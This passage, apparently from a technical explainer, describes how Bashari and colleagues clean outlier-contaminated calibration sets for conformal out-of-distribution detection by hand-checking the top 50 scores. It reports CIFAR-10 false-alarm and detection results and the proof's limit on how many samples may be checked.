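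Deleting the highest calibration scores also removes some true ID samples. If the 20 outliers scored no higher than ID samples do, deleting the top 2% of scores would lower the threshold enough to give about 6.9% false alarms.

Bashari and colleagues instead check the 50 highest-scoring samples by hand and delete only the confirmed outliers. They tested this with CIFAR-10 as ID data, six OOD datasets and a nearest-neighbour detector, contaminating the training and calibration sets equally. These are the average false alarm rates for a 1% target:

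| Outliers in the calibration set | No cleaning | Highest scores deleted | 50 samples checked | All outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

With 3% contamination, checking 50 samples raised the average detection rate to 1.52 times its value without cleaning, while removing every outlier raised it to 1.55 times. The gap was wider with 5% contamination (1.79 versus 1.96 times), probably because 50 checks could no longer find all the outliers.

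A small, clean calibration set made with the same 50 checks on randomly chosen samples was useless at this target. The detector never flagged anything, because 50 samples are too few to give a p-value as low as 1%.

The proof that the false alarm rate stays close to the target requires the number of checked samples to be at most $\alpha(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration samples. With 50 checks and a 1% target, $n$ must be at least 4,999. In an experiment on the Shuttle dataset, the false alarm rate stayed within its 2% target even with more checked samples than the proof allows.
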